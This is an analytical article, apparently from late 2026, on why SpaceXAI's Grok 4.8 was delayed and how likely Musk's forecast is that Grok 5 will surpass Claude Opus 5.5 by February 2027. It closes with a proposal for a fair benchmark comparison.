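When SpaceXAI stopped using JAX and SGLang, it had to write its own code for computing gradients, moving data between chips and recovering when a chip fails during a run. It then had to check that the new code gave the right answers. Errors in training software are hard to find because they often don't stop the program. Instead, the model learns less well than it should, and engineers may first blame the data.

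The work also has to be repeated whenever the model's design changes. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026) describes adapting SGLang to a large new model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's unusual design broke most of the software's assumptions. LMSYS worked with teams from Alibaba, Nvidia and AMD to have support ready on launch day, whereas a company with private software has to do all of this itself.

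The order in which SpaceXAI wrote its software may explain why the delay fell between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In May Musk planned to finish the training software first, then write the software for running models, which reinforcement learning would use. By September SpaceXAI was using the new training software on Grok 4.8. In November, 快科技 reports, Musk blamed the lost time on rewriting the systems for reinforcement learning and for running the model. The simplest reading is that pretraining ended roughly on time and SpaceXAI then had to finish those systems before it could continue. Pretraining may also have overrun, as the reports of Musk's remarks don't give its end date.

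Rewriting training software can save time overall even if it makes the first model late. Suppose the later stages of training take eight weeks with the old software and four with the new, and writing the new software delays training by six weeks. The first model then takes ten weeks instead of eight, but the second takes only four, so the company finishes both in fourteen weeks instead of sixteen. Musk had originally said the new software was for Grok 5, so Grok 4.8 has partly served as a trial run for the software, and some of the delay to Grok 4.8 may save time on Grok 5.

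### The fine-tuning data

SpaceXAI also extensively changed the examples it used for supervised fine-tuning. Musk did not say what was wrong with the old ones. SpaceXAI had used Grok 4.5 to write the examples for Grok 4.6, so it may have wanted examples from a better model, or stricter checks on them.

Better fine-tuning examples can make reinforcement learning much more productive, because more tasks then produce the mix of successes and failures that the model learns from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include at least one success and one failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. When p is 1%, that chance is about 8%, so the model learns nothing from more than nine tenths of such tasks. If better fine-tuning raises p to 10%, the chance rises to 57%, and the model learns from about seven times as many tasks even though it still fails most attempts.

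Changing the examples takes time because the stages build on one another. SpaceXAI would have to write and check the new data, repeat the fine-tuning and only then begin reinforcement learning. If it changed the data after reinforcement learning had started, it would probably have had to restart that stage. A restart could also reconcile Musk's two announcements, since a first attempt in September might have failed, though he has not said so.

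### What 2.5 trillion parameters means

Grok 4.5 and 4.6 each had 1.5 trillion parameters. Musk put Grok 4.7 at 2.1 trillion, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. Grok 4.8 is 1.67 times the size of Grok 4.5 but only 1.19 times the size of Grok 4.7, which it will replace.

At one byte per parameter, Grok 4.8 takes up 2.5 terabytes of memory and Grok 4.5 takes up 1.5. A GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes, so Grok 4.8 would need at least nine chips just to hold its parameters, compared with six for Grok 4.5. Engineers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely. LMSYS offered Alibaba's model in a format that uses about half a byte per parameter. At that precision, Grok 4.8 would take up about 1.25 terabytes. Training takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the software also has to store gradients and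 a record of recent adjustments.

The extra parameters should make Grok 4.8 somewhat better, but the benefit of size shrinks as models grow. The avoidable part of a model's prediction error is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of its size, if it has enough good training text. By that rule, 1.67 times as many parameters would remove about 16% of the avoidable error, and the step up from Grok 4.7 would remove only about 6%.

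Total size is an even weaker guide when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Grok 4.5 is a "mixture of experts", according to 量子位, and Grok 4.8 probably is too. In such a model, many layers contain a large number of separate blocks, called experts, and a small component sends each token to only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, almost as many as Grok 4.8, but uses only 95 billion of them per token, about 4%. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 512 experts and uses ten for each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters that uses 35 billion per token.

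The reports of Musk's remarks give only the total parameter count for Grok 4.8. If the model uses 4% of its parameters for each token, it uses 100 billion. A 1.5-trillion-parameter model that used 8% would use 120 billion, so it would do more arithmetic per token despite being much smaller. The experts left idle for one token may still hold knowledge needed for another. But a buyer can't infer from the total alone how capable the model is, how fast it runs or what it costs to run.

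In earlier Grok models, neither performance nor speed depended only on size. Grok 4.6 clearly outscored Grok 4.5 with the same number of parameters. Musk had expected Grok 4.7, a larger model, to be slightly slower to serve than Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI launched it at the same speed and price.

### Musk's view of the unfinished model

Musk was less positive about Grok 4.8 on 10 November than in his September promise. He called it very different from Grok 4.7 but said its current state did not impress him. According to 快科技, he also thought SpaceXAI was now rebuilding the foundations properly and predicted that the model would become something special.

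These statements are consistent. Grok 4.7 was far behind Opus 5.5, so a model can clearly improve on Grok 4.7 and still trail Opus 5.5.

Musk's statement that the scores were rising is not very informative, because reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks like those in many benchmarks, so scores almost always rise while it is working properly. Knowing how high the scores were and how fast they were climbing would have been more useful, but he gave no figures.

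Musk had also said that SpaceXAI does not tune Grok for benchmarks, which he considers cheating. 快科技 suspects that he was preparing to excuse poor scores for Grok 4.8 by saying that its rivals had cheated. The suspicion is reasonable, because the company evidently cares about scores. It published long tables of results for Grok 4.6 and 4.7, and Musk personally advertised first place on CursorBench in August. But publishing results does not mean that the company trained its models on the tests. If Grok 4.8 did about as well against its rivals on tests with secret questions as on public ones, there would be little reason to suspect tuning.

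### The Grok Bot trial and the position in early December

Musk said on 10 November that some Grok Bot users would get access to Grok 4.8 later that week. Schock reports that Musk expected another one or two weeks of refinement after this limited release. If the release began on time, the refinement should have ended by about 29 November.

Grok Bot is a convenient place to test an unfinished model. People use it for many kinds of real work, and SpaceXAI can send a few requests to Grok 4.8 and the rest to models it already trusts. But the app hides which model answered. Even someone who used Grok 4.8 every day might not know it, and could hardly publish a fair comparison with Opus 5.5.

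The 29 November issue of *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group, relays reports that several variants of Grok 4.8 were being tested through Grok Bot. These reports are second-hand, but they fit Musk's October remark about a fast version. SpaceXAI had not published test scores, a price, a release date or the identifier programmers would need to call the model.

The variants might be successive stages of one training run, or versions of different sizes. A version built for speed could well have far fewer than 2.5 trillion parameters, so a model released as Grok 4.8 might not be the one whose size Musk announced. According to Schock, it was still unclear in December which version SpaceXAI would release widely.

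Schock found that little had changed by 6 December. SpaceXAI's developer release notes still listed Grok 4.7, from 21 September, as its newest text model. The only news was a rumour that Grok 4.8 would come out on 9 December, based on a teaser image on X with a "9" in one corner, which the person who posted it took for a date. SpaceXAI had not confirmed the rumour, and Schock found no independent support for it.

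The image is weak evidence, but a release in December would fit the earlier timetable. Grok 4.5 took about five weeks from the start of reinforcement learning to release, and five weeks from 10 November is 15 December. An earlier start would make that date earlier, but the larger model and untried software could easily delay it.

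## The forecast that Grok 5 will overtake Opus 5.5

SpaceXAI had not released Grok 5 by 6 December 2026, almost a year after the first deadline Musk set for it. In his reply of 10 November, Musk implied that Grok 5 could surpass Claude Opus 5.5 by about 10 February 2027.

### Size, hardware and training

Musk described Grok 5 in most detail at an investment conference on 14 November 2025. 新智元 reports that he said it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4. It would handle text, images, video and audio, follow live video and build its own tools to solve problems. In April 2026 he said that seven models were being trained at once on Colossus II, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5, and SpaceXAI has not published Grok 5's final size.

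SpaceX was vaguer in the filing for its share sale. It said the next Grok would grow to "multiple trillions of parameters" and called this a "step change" in reasoning and intelligence, according to the news article *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026).

Grok 5 would have 2.4 times as many parameters as Grok 4.8 at the smaller size and four times as many at the larger. If avoidable error falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of parameter count, the increase would remove about 25% of that error at the smaller size and 37% at the larger, compared with about 6% for the step from Grok 4.7 to Grok 4.8. So Grok 5 should gain much more from size than Grok's recent releases did.

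Grok's history is a reason for caution, however. If 6 trillion parameters is double the size of Grok 4's base, Grok 4 had about 3 trillion, more than Grok 4.8 has. Yet Axios described Grok 4.5, which had half as many parameters as Grok 4, as SpaceXAI's smartest model yet when it launched. Better data and training evidently made up for the smaller size.

新智元 gives a more recent example, GLM-5.4 from the Chinese company Zhipu, which has 750 billion parameters but reportedly performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion. GLM-5.4 passes its intermediate results through some of its layers several times, so it does more computation for each token without adding parameters.

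A very large Grok 5 could also lose some of Grok's price advantage. At one byte per parameter, it would need at least 21 GB300 chips to hold 6 trillion parameters, or 35 to hold 10 trillion, compared with nine for Grok 4.8.

SpaceX also plans to train Grok 5 on everything it has recorded in about 25 years of building rockets and satellites. Musk told investors on 4 August that this would make Grok "by far the best engineer", according to SpaceX's transcript (2026). No competitor has this data, and it may well help with engineering. It is less obviously useful for office work, where Opus 5.5 had a large lead over Grok 4.7.

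That month CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, reported that SpaceXAI had confirmed Grok 5 was in training. It is unclear whether this was one of the runs Musk mentioned in April. He had intended to train Grok 5 with the company's new training software, whose first version was still unfinished in May. SpaceXAI must therefore have started the April runs on older software, then either moved one to the new software or started again.

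### Musk's forecasts for Grok 4.9 and Grok 5

The earliest forecasts come from Musk's posts on X in 2025, which the British news site TechRound quotes. He wrote that training would start "in a few weeks" and promised the model by the end of that year. The table shows the status of these and his later forecasts as of 6 December 2026.

| Date made | Forecast | Date promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
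| Second half of 2025 | Grok 5 training starts | Within a few weeks | In training by August 2026; start date unclear |
| Second half of 2025 | Grok 5 release | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Late 2025 | Grok 5 release | First quarter of 2026 | Missed |
| Late 2025 | Grok 5 is the smartest AI on every measure | On release | Open |
| 14 November 2025 | Grok 5 has about a 10% chance of being AGI | None | Open |
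| 4 August 2026 | Grok 5 release | End of 2026 | Open |
| 14 September 2026 | Grok 4.9 might match Fable or GPT-6 Astra | None | Open; Grok 4.9 unreleased |
| 14 September 2026 | Grok 5 might surpass everything | None | Open |
| 14 September 2026 | Grok 5 will be AGI | None | Open |
| 10 November 2026 | Grok 5 surpasses Opus 5.5 | Perhaps two or three months later | Open |

Musk has missed both of his release dates for Grok 5 that have passed. In late 2025 he expected the model within about four months, and in August 2026 he still thought it might take almost five more months.

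The latest release date Musk has stated outright for Grok 5 is the end of 2026. By his November forecast, he probably meant that the release had slipped into early 2027, though Grok 5 could still come out in December and surpass Opus 5.5 after some further training.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. In 2025 Musk wrote that xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5 and that he had never thought so before. He later put the chance at about 10%. By September 2026 he sounded much surer. When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that it would be Grok 5, according to IT之家. The reply was short, so he may only have meant that Grok 5 was the first model worth asking about. He named no test for AGI, so he could declare success or postpone it as he liked.

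In September, Musk expected Grok 4.8 to be clearly better than Grok 4.7, Grok 4.9 to be perhaps level with Fable or GPT-6 Astra, and Grok 5 to be perhaps ahead of everything. The best Fable model on general sale at the time was Fable 5.1. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 matched it on most work, so a Grok 4.9 that equalled Fable 5.1 would be roughly level with Opus 5.5 too. Musk's September forecasts therefore agreed with his November one in putting Grok 4.8 behind Opus 5.5 and Grok 5 ahead of it.

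Musk was less consistent about timing. If SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.8 on 15 December and then returns to its earlier pace of one model every five or six weeks, Grok 4.9 would arrive between 19 and 26 January. Grok 5 would follow between 23 February and 9 March, after the window Musk gave. SpaceXAI could still meet that window by skipping Grok 4.9 or by finishing Grok 5 in parallel with it.

### How much weight "within months" deserves

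Musk's forecasts for smaller Grok models were more accurate than his forecasts for Grok 5, though most were too early. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gives the target for the model that became Grok 4.5, and SpaceX's August transcript gives the targets for the next two models.

| Model | Target | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Mid-June | 8 July | About three weeks |
| Grok 4.6 | "Probably next week", said on 4 August | 12 August | None |
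| Grok 4.7 | Three or four weeks after 4 August | 21 September | Three to four weeks |
| Grok 4.8 | End of October, on the monthly schedule | Not by 6 December | At least five weeks |

The one punctual release was only eight days away when Musk announced it, so he probably already had a nearly finished model. Grok 4.7 took 48 days instead of the promised 21 to 28, about twice as long. If the same happens with Grok 5, his two or three months become four to six, and the model would surpass Opus 5.5 between March and May 2027. But SpaceXAI has already spent about three times as long on Grok 5 as the four months Musk expected in late 2025, and a delay of that proportion would move the date to between May and August.

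Musk's record also suggests a roughly 25% chance that he will meet the next deadline. He met one of six deadlines, counting the four in the table above and the two that Grok 5 has missed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, which gives (1 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 25%. Counting only the two Grok 5 deadlines gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), which is also 25%.

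The formula gives the six deadlines equal weight, although some are more informative than others. A forecast from November should be better than one from 2025, because Musk now knows how the larger models are turning out and has most of the new software working. But SpaceXAI has never released a model anywhere near this large, and even Grok 4.8 was taking much longer than planned. The chance that Grok 5 will be on general sale by 10 February therefore seems to be about 25%.

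For the forecast to come true, Grok 5 also has to be better than Opus 5.5. If a finished Grok 5 has a 70% chance of that, the chance that it is both released in time and better is about 18%. The 70% is a guess, but even if Grok 5 were certain to be better, the combined chance would be only 25%. The forecast is therefore weak evidence that Grok 5 will surpass Opus 5.5 in February, and rather better evidence that it will do so eventually.

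News that SpaceXAI had finished pretraining Grok 5 would justify a higher estimate. Grok 4.5 was released about six weeks after its pretraining ended. At that pace, SpaceXAI would have to finish pretraining Grok 5 by about 30 December to release it by 10 February.

### The case for the forecast

The best argument for Musk's forecast is that SpaceX is adding computing power very quickly. Its data centres had a capacity of 400 megawatts in mid-2025 and 1.4 gigawatts a year later. In August the company expected more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. By 20 October Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts, and SpaceX was installing about 200,000 GB300 chips a month, according to 智通财经's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's quarterly call with investors. He raised this capacity forecast while his model releases were falling behind schedule.

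More chips let SpaceXAI train larger models on more text and run more attempts during reinforcement learning. Mistakes also do less damage, because a company with spare chips can test several training recipes at once or restart a failed run without stopping other work.

But SpaceX rents much of this capacity to other companies, including Anthropic. In August it said it had just signed another $6.7 billion of six-month computing contracts, which would start to ramp up in October. Those six months include the end of 2026 and all of Musk's window for Grok 5, and SpaceXAI can't use the rented chips for Grok during that time.

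The largest increase will also come too late. Musk said in October that SpaceX would finish a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units, Nvidia's next generation after the GB300, by the end of June 2027, so it may not be ready until more than four months after 10 February. He expected the cluster to help Grok become possibly the best model, or at least a very competitive one, which is a more modest forecast than his September remark that Grok 5 might surpass everything.

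Musk blamed Grok 4.8's delay on the rewrite of the company's software, which he said in December had taken six to eight months. Computing power was not the cause here, either. Engineers who had worked on Starlink and Starship helped with the rewrite, 新智元 reports. Musk expected new models to benefit gradually, so Grok 5 may get only part of the improvement, but SpaceXAI won't have to write the same software again.

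Grok's recent progress is the other good argument. Grok 4.6 came five weeks after Grok 4.5 and scored five points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Grok 4.7 then scored 90 points higher than Grok 4.6 on GDPval-AA, the test of office work. If each new version gained another 90 points, the ratings would be:

| Model | GDPval-AA rating |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 1695 |
| Grok 4.8, projected | 1785 |
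| Opus 5.5 | 1846 |
| Grok 4.9, projected | 1875 |
| Grok 5, projected | 1965 |

This simple projection gives the same order as Musk's forecasts, with Grok 4.8 behind Opus 5.5 and Grok 5 well ahead. It probably overstates Grok's progress, because Grok 4.7 ran at a higher effort setting than Grok 4.6. Gains also tend to be harder to achieve as a model approaches the best available. Even if Grok gained only 60 points per version, Grok 5 would reach 1875 and narrowly pass Opus 5.5.

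The improvement per release therefore supports Musk's forecast, but releases have slowed. Grok 4.6 and 4.7 each came out within 40 days of the previous version, but 76 days had passed since Grok 4.7 by 6 December.

### Overtaking Opus 5.5 and leading the field

Anthropic already had a stronger public model than Opus 5.5 when Musk made his forecast. It had published results for Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

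The index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. A Grok 5 that scored 30% would clearly beat Opus 5.5 on this test but still be well behind Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2 also did better than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. This test puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. The best models had scored under 1% in March, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test.

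GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 100% in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. So changing the software around the model added almost 30 points, three times the gap between the two companies' models on the standard setup. If SpaceXAI reported a Grok 5 score from its own setup, the setup alone could make Grok look better than Opus 5.5.

Anthropic may also replace Opus 5.5 before Grok 5 arrives. In early December, according to 新智元, people were sharing demonstrations they attributed to a test version of "Opus 5.6", though Anthropic had not confirmed the model existed. The rumour is plausible, because Opus 5.5 came only about two months after Opus 5. By February, Musk could be right about Opus 5.5, but it might no longer be the best Opus available. When he compared Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.7 in July, Opus 4.7 was already one version out of date.

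Surpassing Opus 5.5 would still matter commercially, because many customers will keep buying the cheaper Opus line whichever model is strongest. If Grok 5 did the same work better at a similar price, it would appeal to them even if it ranked third or fourth overall.

Leading the field is much harder than passing Opus 5.5, because Grok 5 would have to beat the best models available on the day it comes out. In September, when the strongest public models were Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, Musk said Grok 5 might surpass "everything". Within two months the makers of both models had replaced them. The chance that Grok 5 leads the field by 10 February is therefore well below the 18% estimated for passing Opus 5.5.

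### Epoch AI's test of real work

A high benchmark score might not mean that Grok 5 is better at the work its customers want done. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the AI research group Epoch AI tested six other recent models on tasks from its own work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, even though the two models roughly tie on the ECI, Epoch's own composite index. Anyone choosing between them by ECI score would have missed that 17-point difference.

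None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Benchmarks with short, fixed answers rarely expose these faults, because the question already specifies what to look for.

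The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. This is a problem for any test graded by a model. If Grok graded Grok 5's reports, or Claude graded Opus 5.5's, the score could partly measure the grader's bias toward its own style.

Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, so another employer might rank the models differently. SpaceX's engineers could well prefer Grok 5 for rocket design if it was trained on 25 years of their records. But Epoch doesn't sell either model, and it judged the kind of open-ended work a buyer would otherwise give to an employee.

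The result also helps in assessing Musk's AGI forecast. A model that matched people at nearly all intellectual work should meet Epoch's employee standard on most of these tasks. The best models of November 2026 met it on none of them, so Grok 5 could be considerably better than Opus 5.5 without being close to AGI.

### What would count as overtaking

Musk's forecast doesn't specify a test, so he could say it came true after almost any good result. If two equally good models take ten tests and each is equally likely to win any of them, a given model has a 99.9% chance of winning at least one (1 − (1/2)¹⁰). A single first place, like the one he advertised on CursorBench in August, would therefore be very weak evidence that Grok 5 is better. Winning eight or more of the ten would be much stronger evidence, because luck alone would produce that only about 5% of the time.

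A fair comparison needs named tests, chosen before Grok 5's scores are known. These three cover different kinds of work and already have a score for Opus 5.5:

| Test | Kind of work | Opus 5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 59% |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | About 21% |

Artificial Analysis produced the scores for FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic published the Remote Labor Index score, so an outside group should repeat that test. CursorBench is a poor choice because SpaceX owns it.

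Grok 5 should have to win all three by more than chance would explain. On a test with 200 tasks, a score of 21% has a standard error of about three points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about four. A lead of less than eight points could easily be luck, so Grok 5 would need nearly 30% to beat a score of 21% on a freelance test of that size. If it won on coding but lost on research, it would be accurate to say only that it had overtaken Opus 5.5 at coding.

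Both models should run in the same neutral software, because Grok 4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra each did much better in setups designed for them. Both should also be the standard versions sold to the public, unlike Grok 4 Heavy, which Musk compared with GPT-5 in 2025.

Effort settings aren't comparable between companies, so the testers should give both models the same budget per task. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at about $1 a task and 58 at about $10. If Grok 5 scored 50 at both prices, it would win by 15 points at $1 and lose by 8 at $10. The fairest solution is to publish results for at least two budgets and say that Grok 5 has overtaken Opus 5.5 outright only if it wins at all of them.

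People who work for neither company should mark the open-ended tasks without knowing which model wrote each answer. They should use a written standard, as Epoch did, because a polished report can hide weak analysis.

Lastly, the test needs a deadline. The longer period Musk mentioned ends on 10 February 2027, though he hedged it with "perhaps". For the forecast to succeed in full, Grok 5 should be on general sale by then. Independent testers can finish a few weeks later, as long as they test the version available on that day. If Grok 5 came out in May and won, that would confirm Musk's view of what the model could do but not his estimate of when it would be ready.
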